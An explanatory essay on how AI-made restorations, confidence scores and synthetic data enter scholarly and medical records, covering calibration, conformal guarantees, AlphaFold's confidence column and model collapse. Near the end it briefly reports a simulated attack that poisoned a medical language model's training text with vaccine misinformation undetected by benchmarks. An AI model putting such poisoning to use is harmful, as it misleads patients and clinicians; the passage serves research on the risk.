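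Even if it doesn't, a hidden signal in the wording would not help, because detecting one usually takes a long passage, and three restored letters are far too few. The Act also requires people who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception makes sense for a newspaper, where readers mainly need to know who answers for an article. But in a scholarly edition, a restored word is still a reconstruction even after an editor approves it.

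### What a mark needs to record

None of these systems fully meets the needs of a later reader, although EpiDoc comes close for ancient texts. For the gravestone, a sufficient record could be quite short:

```
Surviving text:  ---doros
Restoration:     Dio (letters 1-3)
Made by:         model name and version, date; accepted by the cataloguer
Worked from:     printed transcription, not the stone or a photograph
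Alternatives:    Theo, Isi
```

The first two lines show exactly which part the model supplied. Keeping them as separate fields also gives some protection if software mishandles the data. In the invented database, the import routine turned "[Dio]doros" into "Diodoros" by removing the two brackets. If a new system discarded the restoration field instead, the entry would read "---doros", which is clearly incomplete.

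If a record names the model, readers can see when two databases with the same restoration relied on the same model. The version matters too, because a later one may give a different answer. If researchers discover that one version favours names typical of papyri, as Apollo Restore did, they can look for other restorations made with that version.

A reference to the right document can still mislead if the model drew on something else. In *ArchiveLens*, Wu, Yang and Deng (2026) describe a system that extracts information about buildings from old fire insurance maps of Chicago. They criticise earlier databases for cutting the link to the original map, and instruct their system to cite the map sheet after every factual claim. But the model that reads a sheet's city and year also receives the image's filename, with an instruction to rely on it heavily. If an archivist typed the wrong year into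 the filename, the database could repeat the mistake and cite the map as its source. The mark should therefore name what the model used, which for a restored inscription is often an editor's transcription.

Alternative reconstructions are the part that editions most often leave out, partly because print has little room for them. A database has room for them and could also store the model's probability for each one, if those numbers are reliable enough to help. Even without the probabilities, the historian looking for early worshippers of Isis could search for names beginning with "Isi-" and find this stone, with Isidoros listed as a possible reading.

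## Does showing a model's confidence help people who use the record?

Showing a model's confidence often changes how people use its output, but experiments have found little consistent improvement in their decisions. The confidence score can help someone who consults the record years later only if somebody saved it with the reconstruction and the reader knows what it measures.

### What a confidence score should mean

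In the gravestone example, the model gave the name Diodoros a probability of 55%. One stone can't show whether that was a good estimate, since the man either was a Diodoros or wasn't. A developer has to collect many restorations with similar scores and count the correct ones. If about 55% of the restorations scored at 55% are right, and the same holds at every other level, the model is calibrated. An invented test of 1,000 restorations might give these results:

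| Stated confidence | Restorations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of restorations in group m, n is the total, accₘ is the share that are correct and confₘ is the stated confidence. The model in the table has an error of 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 percentage points. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) uses a similar formula to compare an AI's real accuracy with the accuracy people attribute to it.

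A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful. This model was right 73% of the time overall, so it could have reached an error of zero by attaching 73% to every restoration, but readers could not have used that score to tell a strong restoration from a weak one. Opposite errors can also cancel out. If a model gives 90% to 800 formulas, of which 98% are right, and to 200 names, of which 58% are right, then 900 of the 1,000 are right. The 90% looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is far too high for the names.

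### A hundred errors in a thousand

Even perfect calibration leaves errors in the record. If 1,000 restorations each have a well-calibrated score of 90%, about 100 of them are wrong, and readers can't tell from the scores which ones. If a database omits the scores, readers can't see that any of the restorations are uncertain.

Scores that vary are more useful, if the database keeps them. Suppose that half of 1,000 restorations have a score of 99% and half have 81%, so the average is still 90%. About 95 of the 100 errors are then in the lower-scoring half. A scholar with time to re-examine 500 stones could find nearly all of the errors by checking that half, but would find only about 50 by choosing stones at random from a database without scores.

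Developers can test calibration only on gaps whose contents they know, such as the letters that Assael and colleagues hid to test Ithaca. Historians' queries tend to include fewer easy formulas than these tests do. If half of the queries were formulas and half were names, the same model's predictions scored at 90% in the example above would be right only 78% of the time, and nobody would notice because the correct answers are lost.

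Speech recognition has a similar weakness. Its confidence scores seem to become less accurate as recognition gets worse, according to Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. The transcripts that most need checking therefore tend to have the least reliable scores.

### Percentages, lists and dates

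Readers can misunderstand even the simplest display, a single answer with a percentage. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, describe software that showed students a diagnosis for a knee X-ray with a "confidence" of |2p − 1|, where p is the model's estimated probability of disease. When p was 75%, the screen showed 50%, which a student could easily have taken to mean that the diagnosis was as likely to be wrong as right. When p was 50%, the screen showed 0%, as if the diagnosis were certain to be wrong. The researchers did not test how the students understood these numbers.

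Ithaca lists twenty candidates, so users don't have to rely on a single answer. But a ranking without probabilities can mislead, since the first candidate may lead the second by 90% to 2% or by 30% to 29%. The correct text was also missing from the list in about 22% of tests. A historian comparing twenty candidates could forget that all of them may be wrong, so a line giving the probability of "none of these" would be a useful reminder.

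A model can show its confidence in a date by spreading probability over a timeline. Ithaca gives a probability to each of the 160 decades between 800 BC and AD 800, and Aeneas also produces a distribution. Google DeepMind tested Aeneas on the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, whose date historians dispute. Aeneas produced a smaller peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. A single average date would have hidden the two peaks. If the earlier peak held a third of the probability and the later one two thirds, the average would be about AD 8, which is outside both.

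Alison Cooley, the historian who examined the result, says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas "hedged its bets" and so reflected the current division among scholars. Thea Sommerschield, one of Aeneas's creators, told Science News that this match was exciting. Showing this uncertainty is certainly better than showing a single date. But the match is weak evidence that the model's confidence is well calibrated, because one text can't test calibration and such models learn partly from historians' opinions. In Ithaca's training data, for instance, an inscription that historians dated between 300 and 250 BC was assigned a 20% probability for each of the five decades.

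Assael and colleagues ran a more demanding test of Ithaca's dating by removing a group of disputed Athenian decrees from its training data, where they were labelled as earlier than 446/5 BC. Ithaca dated the decrees to 421 BC on average, close to the later dates that recent scholarship proposes. This result could not have come from memorising the old labels for those decrees.

### Scores for single words

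Speech recognisers can score their confidence in every word of a transcript, and an editing program can underline the doubtful ones. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with nine recognisers and 90 English recordings. For each transcript they used the cut-off score that worked best, which can only be identified with the correct text. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the flags covered only 36% to 64% of the errors.

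At Whisper's average rates, a transcript with 40 scored errors would have about 45 flagged words. Roughly 22 of them would be errors and 23 would be correct words. An editor who checked only the flagged words would miss the other 18 errors.

Words that the recogniser leaves out have no confidence score, so the researchers had to exclude 7,489 omissions from their analysis. If a patient says "no allergies" and the transcript has only "allergies", the missing "no" can't be underlined, and "allergies" may well have a high score because the patient did say it.

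### What a guarantee for a scan promises

For scans, software can colour each pixel by how uncertain the model is. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) notes that some of these maps are only heuristic, meaning that nothing guarantees how often the true value lies within the stated range. A method called conformal prediction can add a guarantee, in four steps:

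1. Researchers set aside scans with full measurements that the model never saw in training.
2. They reconstruct each scan from fewer measurements and compare the error with the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
3. They find how much wider or narrower that estimate must be to cover, say, 90% of the errors.
4. They adjust the estimate for each new patient in the same way, which gives an interval around the model's value.

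If w is the true value, C(y) is the interval computed from the scanner's data y, and α is the accepted rate of failure, the guarantee is

P(w ∈ C(y)) ≥ 1 − α.

*CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies this to quantities that doctors measure from a fast scan, and proposes using the width of the interval to decide when the scanner can stop. This use of confidence is unusually practical because a wide interval leads to more measurements while the patient is still in the scanner.

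The guarantee is an average over patients, and it assumes that new patients resemble the earlier ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a small lesion. If the interval contains the true value for 900 of the other 950 patients but for none of the 50 with a lesion, its coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee still holds. Likewise, if 90% of the single-pixel intervals in a 320 by 320 pixel image are right, about 10,000 pixels fall outside their intervals, and these could include all 25 pixels of a small lesion.

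The guarantee also averages over the sets of scans that someone might have used to calibrate the model. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model that classifies tissue samples, aiming for 90% coverage. With ten calibration images, 19% of the attempts gave less than 85% coverage. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images. A hospital that calibrates its software only once may not know whether its coverage falls short.

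Researchers can seek separate guarantees for particular diseases, but they need enough cases of each one. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) certified a 5% limit on severe errors for a whole collection of skin images, but had too little evidence to do so for squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. There were too few severe cases to certify a 1% limit, even if the model had made no errors. A 90% guarantee that holds on average is useful for planning a screening service, but a doctor can't take it to mean that a particular spot has a 90% chance of being real.

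Doctors also need to know why a model is uncertain. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* points out that most clinical systems use one score for both unavoidable randomness and gaps in the model's knowledge. More training data could reduce only the second. The paper warns that clinicians may mistake a gap in the model's training for a sign that the patient's case is complicated.

### AlphaFold's numbers in the wrong column

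A confidence score included in a file can still mislead people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid in a protein a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 (low) to 100 (high). It stores this score in a column that normally holds the B-factor, a measure of how blurred an atom's position is. A low B-factor means a well-determined position, so the two scales run in opposite directions.

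Crystallographers often use an AlphaFold prediction as a starting point for working out a structure from X-ray data. *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE* (2022) explains that if they forget to convert the scores, their software gives the best parts of the prediction the least weight. The conversion has two steps, according to Phenix's *Processing AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and other predicted models*:

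error = 1.5 × e^(4 × (0.7 − s))

B = (8π² / 3) × error²

Here s is the score divided by 100, and the error is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). A score of 95 becomes a B-factor of about 8, and a score of 50 becomes about 293. Without the conversion, the software uses 95 and 50 as the B-factors, which reverses the order of the confident and doubtful parts.

People still make this mistake, although the remedy was published in 2022. In a January 2026 message to a mailing list, quoted in an email reply by jon (2026), the crystallographer Randy Read wrote that "we keep seeing people making this mistake". Another member, Harry Powell, suggested giving predicted confidence its own named field. At present the B-factor column may hold a real B-factor, an estimated error or a confidence score on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Proteopedia notes that some viewing programs reverse their usual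 colours for AlphaFold files, which helps people who look at the picture but not those who pass the file to other software.

Someone who reads the scale correctly can still apply it to the wrong question. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that a high pLDDT score did not mean AlphaFold 3 was better at predicting how a mutation would deform a protein. A stored score should therefore come with a note of what the developer tested it on.

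### Do people make better decisions?

People can learn how far to trust a score if they keep finding out whether the model was right. Li and Steyvers had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour in a field of moving dots. The participants saw the AI's confidence and got immediate feedback. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose scores had no such bias. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of the participants barely learned the pattern. AlphaFold's column can mislead people in much the same way, and they usually don't get feedback that would correct them.

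Users of authoritative records seldom get such feedback either. The historian who finds Diodoros in a database, for example, will probably never learn the man's real name. The task was also unusually favourable, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal participant could have been correct 97% of the time.

Experiments with doctors show that displayed confidence affects how they work. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of a model's outlines on spinal scans. When they also saw the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 (Cohen's d = 0.80, a large effect), and their time per case fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Radiation oncologists in Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues' *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections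 to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* also worked faster with an uncertainty map and were less likely to edit the areas it marked as certain. Relying on the map saves time when it is right but lets errors through where the model is confidently wrong. Trust scores don't measure how often that happens.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found some evidence of this danger. When the AI displayed low confidence, participants agreed with it less (a coefficient of −0.186) and took longer over their diagnoses (0.131), but their performance did not change significantly. High confidence had a very small but statistically significant negative effect on their performance (−0.015), perhaps because they relied too much on an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

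In transcription, Kuhn and colleagues found no benefit from highlighting. They had 36 German speakers correct three transcripts as the recordings played, with no highlighting, moderate highlighting or heavy highlighting. Participants removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors respectively, and the differences were not significant. With moderate highlighting, the odds that participants would change a word were 2.64 times as high if it was flagged, but the flags were wrong so often that this did not improve the result. Participants couldn't replay the audio, so the finding may not apply to a clinician with time to listen again.

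Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and the groups reported relying on the AI to a similar degree. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help, and confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers. The paper also cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis more when it included confidence scores, so the null results may not apply to every task.

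AI advice can raise a person's confidence without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then reconsidered them after seeing an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2%. No comparison group took a second look without AI, so the second look alone might explain part of the increase. Still, a doctor who later reads a confident report may not know that some of the confidence came from an AI.

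The measured benefit also depends on what the researchers treat as ground truth. Baltay and colleagues had 51 secondary-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI, 28 days apart. When their answers were compared with the labels in a public database, the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. But a panel of one radiologist and two trainees graded 23 of the X-rays as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

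The AI was trained on labels from the same database, and most of its apparent help came on the indeterminate X-rays, where it moved students' answers towards the database's. The panel members often disagreed with each other too, so their grades may not be closer to the truth. The study also can't isolate the effect of the confidence score, because students saw it together with the AI's diagnosis and a heatmap.

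Some researchers adjust the displayed probability to suit the reader. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions after a calibrated model's probabilities were altered according to prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks. It also cites earlier work in which an AI that overstated its confidence helped people decide more accurately. Such adjustments may be sensible on a screen, but a record should keep the original probability, because a later program that combined the altered number with other evidence would treat a correction for human psychology as information about the source.

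### Does the number reach the record?

Many of the probabilities these tools produce never reach the record. A historian may see Ithaca's twenty candidate restorations, publish only one, and leave EpiDoc's optional certainty field empty. Some commercial medical software doesn't expose the numbers needed for the method in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

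The software that Baltay and colleagues built for their experiment shows that a fuller record is possible. For every X-ray in the AI session, it stored the student's first diagnosis and confidence, the AI's diagnosis and confidence, the heatmap and the student's final answer. From this, the researchers could tell that the AI's output led students to correct 184 wrong answers and abandon 59 right ones, according to the database's labels. If the software had kept only the final answers, nobody could have separated the students' judgement from the AI's influence.

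Research databases often keep much less. *Ancient Greek votive epigraphy*, a study of Greek religion, uses a collection of 217,863 inscriptions that grew out of the cleaned texts prepared for Ithaca. Those texts no longer show which letters editors restored. The researchers can still check the printed editions for that, but a model's 55% confidence may have been shown only to the person who accepted its suggestion.

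## What happens when later models are trained on the filled-in record?

A model trained on a filled-in record learns earlier guesses along with the observations. Unless someone has marked the guesses, the model can't distinguish them from the observations, and its output drifts towards whatever was already common. In most realistic cases the drift is slow and developers can prevent much of it, but some models have already picked up errors this way.

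### Editors' guesses in the training text

Models that restore Greek inscriptions have learned from editors' guesses since the first one appeared. Assael, Sommerschield and Prag (2019) introduced Pythia, the predecessor of Ithaca, in *Restoring ancient text using deep learning*. To prepare its training text, they deleted the editorial signs around certain letters but kept the letters editors had supplied. Ithaca's developers also kept editors' supplements, and its training did not distinguish them from letters a mason had cut. Ithaca therefore probably learned in part to make the same guesses as editors.

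Supplements may also have affected Ithaca's test scores. Assael and colleagues say they tested it by hiding undamaged text, but the cleaned texts don't show which letters survive on the stone. If some of the hidden letters were supplements, the scores partly measure agreement with editors.

The developers of Aeneas faced the same choice with Latin. Google DeepMind (2025) says they cleaned and combined records from three large databases of inscriptions, all of which print supplements. It describes this work only briefly and doesn't mention whether they kept the supplements.

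Assael and colleagues argue that Ithaca's dating of texts is no more circular than a historian's. The comparison is only partly fair. Historians also learn Greek formulas from restored texts, but a historian who doubts a phrase can check the edition for the brackets that mark restorations. Ithaca's training text has no such brackets.

Even a small collection can contain a lot of conjecture. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,184 medieval notarial documents from Bologna, 725 of which have at least one gap. Experts had inferred the missing text in 3,133 gaps, about half of the total, with an average of about ten characters per gap. Removing the marks that show which text was inferred would make some 32,000 characters of conjecture look like original medieval Latin.

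Language models now add to the conjectures in such collections. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland trained Stoicheia, their Greek restoration model, on about 361 million words, most of them from scanned books. They used another language model to repair scanning errors in about 271 million of those words. They told it to correct only well-known confusions between letters and to discard what it couldn't repair, but they report no manual check of whether it did. They released the repaired text separately from the untouched text, and they warn that using the repaired text as a historical source may carry its errors into scholarship.

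### What the Athenian decrees show

Leaving doubtful material out of the training data can keep a model from repeating an old mistake. Epigraphers long dated Athenian decrees partly by the shape of the letter sigma, holding that no public document with the older, three-bar form was later than 446/5 BC. The database behind Ithaca used this rule to date a group of decrees about Athens's control over other Greek cities. In 1990, laser scanning and enhanced photographs confirmed that one decree with the three-bar sigma dated from 418 BC, 40 years later than its traditional date. Historians have since redated many others to the 420s.

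When Assael and colleagues left the disputed decrees out of Ithaca's training data, its dates differed from the revised ones by an average of 5 years, compared with 27 years for the database's dates. The database put the decree of Kleinias, which regulated the tribute that other cities paid to Athens, in 448/7 BC. Recent scholarship puts it in 425/4, and Ithaca gave 424. Ithaca worked from transcriptions that don't record the shape of a sigma, so it couldn't have applied the old rule directly.

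This is encouraging, but the 27-year average is the error of the database's labels, not of a model trained on them. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how far the old dates would have shifted Ithaca's predictions if the decrees had stayed in its training data.

The revised dates are also scholars' conclusions, so the 5-year figure measures agreement with recent scholarship. Because so many of those dates fall in the 420s, a model that gave 421 BC for every decree would have done fairly well too.

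The developers knew which texts to remove only because historians had argued about them for decades. In the gravestone example, nobody has questioned the name Diodoros, so nobody would think to leave that stone out.

### How a minority reading shrinks

A small bias can grow if people repeatedly refill a record and train new models on the result. Suppose that reading A stands on 80 of 100 stones and reading B on 20. Each time the archive moves to new software, it loses a tenth of its entries at random, and a model trained on the remaining entries fills the holes with the commonest reading. B loses a tenth of its share every time, so after t rounds its share is

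b = 20% × 0.9ᵗ.

| Rounds | Share of B | Odds a new model would give A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 18% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 16.2% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 5.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 13.3 to 1 |

After ten rounds, a new model would be 93% confident in A instead of 80%, although nobody would have learned anything new about the stones. A sceptic who consulted each new version would see support for A grow steadily.

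Marks would prevent this mistake even though they can't restore the lost entries. After ten rounds, about 35 of the 100 entries would still be original, and about seven of those would read B. Someone who counted only the original entries would still get 20%.

Filling the holes at random, with a 20% chance of B, also removes the steady decline. But rare readings can still disappear by chance. Suppose a model learns that a reading appears on one stone in 100, and someone then uses the model to generate 100 entirely new entries. The chance that none of them contains the reading is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those entries would have no basis for producing it.

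### Model collapse and the replies to it

Researchers call an extreme version of this process model collapse. In the best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models lost rare content first, and later ones produced text with little resemblance to the original. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

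The decline was much milder when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round. Few developers would throw away all their real data, so critics soon asked whether collapse would happen in practice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the most important reply in 2024, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the old data in each round with adding new synthetic data to everything already there. For a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship, they could calculate the result exactly. Let e be the average error due to noise in the training data when the first model learns from real data alone. For the nth model in the chain, the error is

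- n × e, if each round replaces the data;
- e × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate.

The tenth model therefore has ten times the original error in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however long the chain. Experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

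Real archives usually grow, so this is reassuring for those who worry that future models will produce gibberish, but less so about individual records. Accumulation works because the original observations stay in the data and remain correct. A database that overwrites "---doros" with "Diodoros" has replaced an observation, even if the database is growing. Adding more data also can't supply the three missing letters, because nobody has read them.

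Researchers still disagree about the effect of small amounts of synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) showed that even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In the stones example, if a thousandth of all entries are refills that always say A, the estimated share of B will be 19.98% instead of 20%. Random error would hide this bias with a hundred stones, but with a billion the error would almost vanish and the bias would remain. "Collapse" here means that more data stop helping, which is a much milder failure than the one in the jackrabbit example.

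In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions. A study by Kazdan and colleagues that year examined a middle case, in which synthetic data accumulate but each new model can train on only a sample of the total. Performance on real data got worse gradually but did not break down.

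Some synthetic text is even useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and found that models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. But rephrasing starts from something a person wrote, while a model that fills a gap has no original to work from.

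The overall share of synthetic data can also be misleading, because guesses are concentrated where evidence is thin. Names filled in by AI might make up a thousandth of the names in all Greek inscriptions but half of those known from one small island. A model trained on this record could then perform well on Greek in general but give a local historian badly wrong answers about that island.

Medical research suggests that a small amount of false text can affect a model when it concentrates on one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with AI-written misinformation about vaccines. The resulting model produced more harmful medical content, yet did as well on standard medical tests as a model trained without the misinformation. This was a simulated attack, and accidental errors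 would seldom all be biased the same way. A restoration model's errors often are, however, because its prior favours the same reading every time.

### Errors that models have already learned

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is the clearest example of a false reading that passed from an archive into language models. No such technique exists. The phrase seems to have come from scans of two 1950s papers printed in two columns. The text-extraction software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other.

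The phrase appeared decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, perhaps because of a translation error. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. By early 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology then tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers and checking how they continued the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers thought the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use to train models.

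The original mistake came from scanning software, not a generative model, but the later steps are the same as for a restored name. Someone saved a false reading in an archive without marking it, and models learned it from there. The test shows that one unnoticed error can persist through several generations of models, but not how often the models use the phrase without such a prompt or how many of the 22 papers contain it because of AI.

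People could trace this error because the phrase is absurd and had hardly any legitimate uses. They couldn't trace a wrongly restored Diodoros the same way, because it would be among thousands of real ones.

### When processed scans pass for raw data

Medical imaging has a version of this problem in which contaminated data make the model look better than it is. In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), Shimron and colleagues studied the use of public MRI images to test methods for faster scanning. These tests need a scanner's raw measurements, but many public databases contain only finished images, so researchers often calculate artificial measurements from those images and treat them as raw.

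A scanner may already have filled in part of the image. Suppose it took 320 by 320 measurements, then added zeros around them to produce a smoother picture of 640 by 640 pixels. A researcher who works backwards from that picture gets 409,600 values, but the scanner measured only 102,400 of them, and the other three quarters come from the added zeros. A test that hides most of the data is then much easier than it looks, because many of the hidden values are zero.

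Shimron and colleagues tried three reconstruction methods, including a neural network, on data with different amounts of processing. The more the data had been processed, the better every method seemed to do. In some cases the measured error was 25% to 48% lower than it should have been. Networks trained on processed data can also blur small details when used on raw measurements.

Nobody in this case had lied about the data. The people who published the images had meant them for other purposes, and a finished image is fine for teaching a model to find tumours. The mistake was using filled-in values to judge a method that fills in values. A restoration model gets the same unfair advantage when its test includes letters that an editor supplied from parallels in the model's training data.

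### AI-written text and images in medical training data

If hospitals save AI-written notes and AI-made images without marking them, the next medical models will learn from both. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulates this for clinical notes, X-ray reports and medical images, using more than 800,000 synthetic items. Each generation of models learned from the previous generation's output.

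The models converged on typical cases. Rare but dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung, disappeared from their output, and the patients they described were increasingly middle-aged men. Their output still sounded confident, but the share of cases in which it gave false reassurance about a serious condition tripled to 40%. After two generations, physicians who read the output without knowing its origin judged it clinically useless.

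These figures describe a bad case, because nobody checked the output before the next round of training. Real hospitals have clinicians who sign the notes, new patients every day and older records that no model wrote. The researchers preserved much more of the variety when they mixed real data back in and filtered the synthetic data for quality, but producing more synthetic data did not help.

The direction of the error is still concerning, because if a note and the model trained on it both omit the same rare finding, their agreement will look like confirmation.

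### When a model's own output improves it

Training on a model's guesses can also work very well. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2021, is the best-known success. Its developers first trained a version on protein structures determined by experiment. They used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins and kept the confident predictions. Then they trained a new model from scratch on a mix of about three quarters predictions and one quarter experimental structures. The new model was more accurate than one trained on experimental structures alone.

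Several things kept the new model from collapsing, even though most of its training set consisted of predicted structures. The proteins themselves were real, so the model saw hundreds of thousands of genuine amino acid sequences that it would otherwise have missed. The developers also made the task harder the second time, for example by giving the model fewer related sequences to work from, so it had to learn to reach the earlier answers from less information.

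Experiments also remained the standard for judging AlphaFold's successor. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimental structures, stopped accepting purely theoretical models in 2006. Predicted structures now have their own database, and websites that show both kinds label which is which. AlphaFold's predictions could therefore improve the successor without becoming the data used to test it.

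Perhaps the most important difference is that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so most of the information needed for the right answer is in the input, and a better model can extract more of it. By contrast, the letters "-doros" do not determine whether a man was called Diodoros or Isidoros. A new model can't learn the right name by training on the old model's guesses, however carefully someone filters them.

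Filtering by confidence can even make matters worse for such gaps. Suppose a developer keeps only restorations with a score of at least 80%. In the collection where A is four times as common as B, the filter keeps every restoration of A and removes every restoration of B, the less common reading.

Training a model on another model's output can sometimes correct its fabrications. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, tended to predict compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Its developers added predictions from an earlier model to its training data. Those predictions showed the same parts as long, loose ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. This worked because the developers knew from other evidence which error to correct.

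Speech recognition developers have both removed machine-made transcripts from training data and trained on them. When Radford and colleagues built Whisper, they tried to remove transcripts written by other recognisers, looking for signs such as missing commas or text entirely in capitals, because earlier research had found that machine-made text could harm a model. For a later version, OpenAI used an earlier Whisper to transcribe four million hours of audio, then trained on those transcripts and one million hours of others. It reported 10% to 20% fewer errors across many languages.

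As with the proteins, the audio was real, so the new model was trained on far more voices. But if the earlier Whisper transcribed words during silence, its successor could have been trained to treat those words as correct. An average improvement across languages would not show whether this had happened. The clues that Radford and colleagues relied on are also becoming less useful, because modern recognisers punctuate well.

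Artificial training texts may also help with Greek. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland used a second training recipe to raise the accuracy of their model's first answers on inscriptions from 71.6% to 73.3%. The recipe included artificial inscriptions in which GPT-4o had changed the word order and substituted synonyms. It also added longer passages and other new material, so the gain can't be credited to the artificial texts alone. The tests used letters from real documents, so at least the model was not scored on GPT-4o's Greek.

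### Keeping guesses out of the answers

A developer who knows which letters are supplements can limit the harm they do in several ways. The simplest is masking, which replaces the supplements with gap symbols so that the model never trains on them. Masking also removes useful context, and it may leave little to train on when texts are very damaged.

A compromise is to include editors' restorations in the model's input but never train it to predict them. Cullhed (2024) put two versions of each edition into the training data, one with the restorations and one with hyphens in their place, and took the letters to be predicted from runs of intact text. The model could therefore learn from the restorations as context, and it was also trained on texts that still had gaps.

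McGovern and colleagues used a similar method for Apollo Restore. They filled every existing gap with the editor's restoration, then hid some of the secure letters and trained the model to predict them. They write that the model "never sees scholarly restorations during training". That is true of the letters it had to predict, but it seems not to be true of the surrounding text, which includes restorations. If an editor wrongly restored a title in one line, the model could still learn to associate that title with the genuine words next to it.

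Making new gaps also allows training on long ones, which editors seldom restore. McGovern and colleagues made gaps of every length from one to 25 letters equally common.

The researchers also measured what happens when a model loses doubtful context. Apollo Restore normally treats dotted letters, where some ink or cutting survives, as certain. When the researchers hid these letters, only in the test, the share of correct first answers fell from 38.0% to 35.8% on everyday papyri and from 20.6% to 19.8% on inscriptions. Hiding supplements during training could have a different effect, but this result suggests that a cautious approach need not make a model much less accurate.

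### Weighting by certainty

Weighting is less drastic than masking. A model in training gets a penalty for each letter it predicts badly, and the developer can make some letters count for less:

penalty = Σ wᵢ × (−log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the letter in the training text, and wᵢ is that letter's weight. A surviving letter might have a weight of 1, a probable supplement 0.5 and a loose conjecture 0.

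Weighting uncertain restorations by the model's confidence reduces the bias towards common readings but doesn't remove it, because they all still count towards the common reading. After the collection of 100 stones loses ten, 72 with A and 18 with B remain. Refilling all ten with A makes B's share 18%. If each refill counts as only 0.8 of a stone, because the model was 80% sure, B's share is 18 out of 98, or 18.4%.

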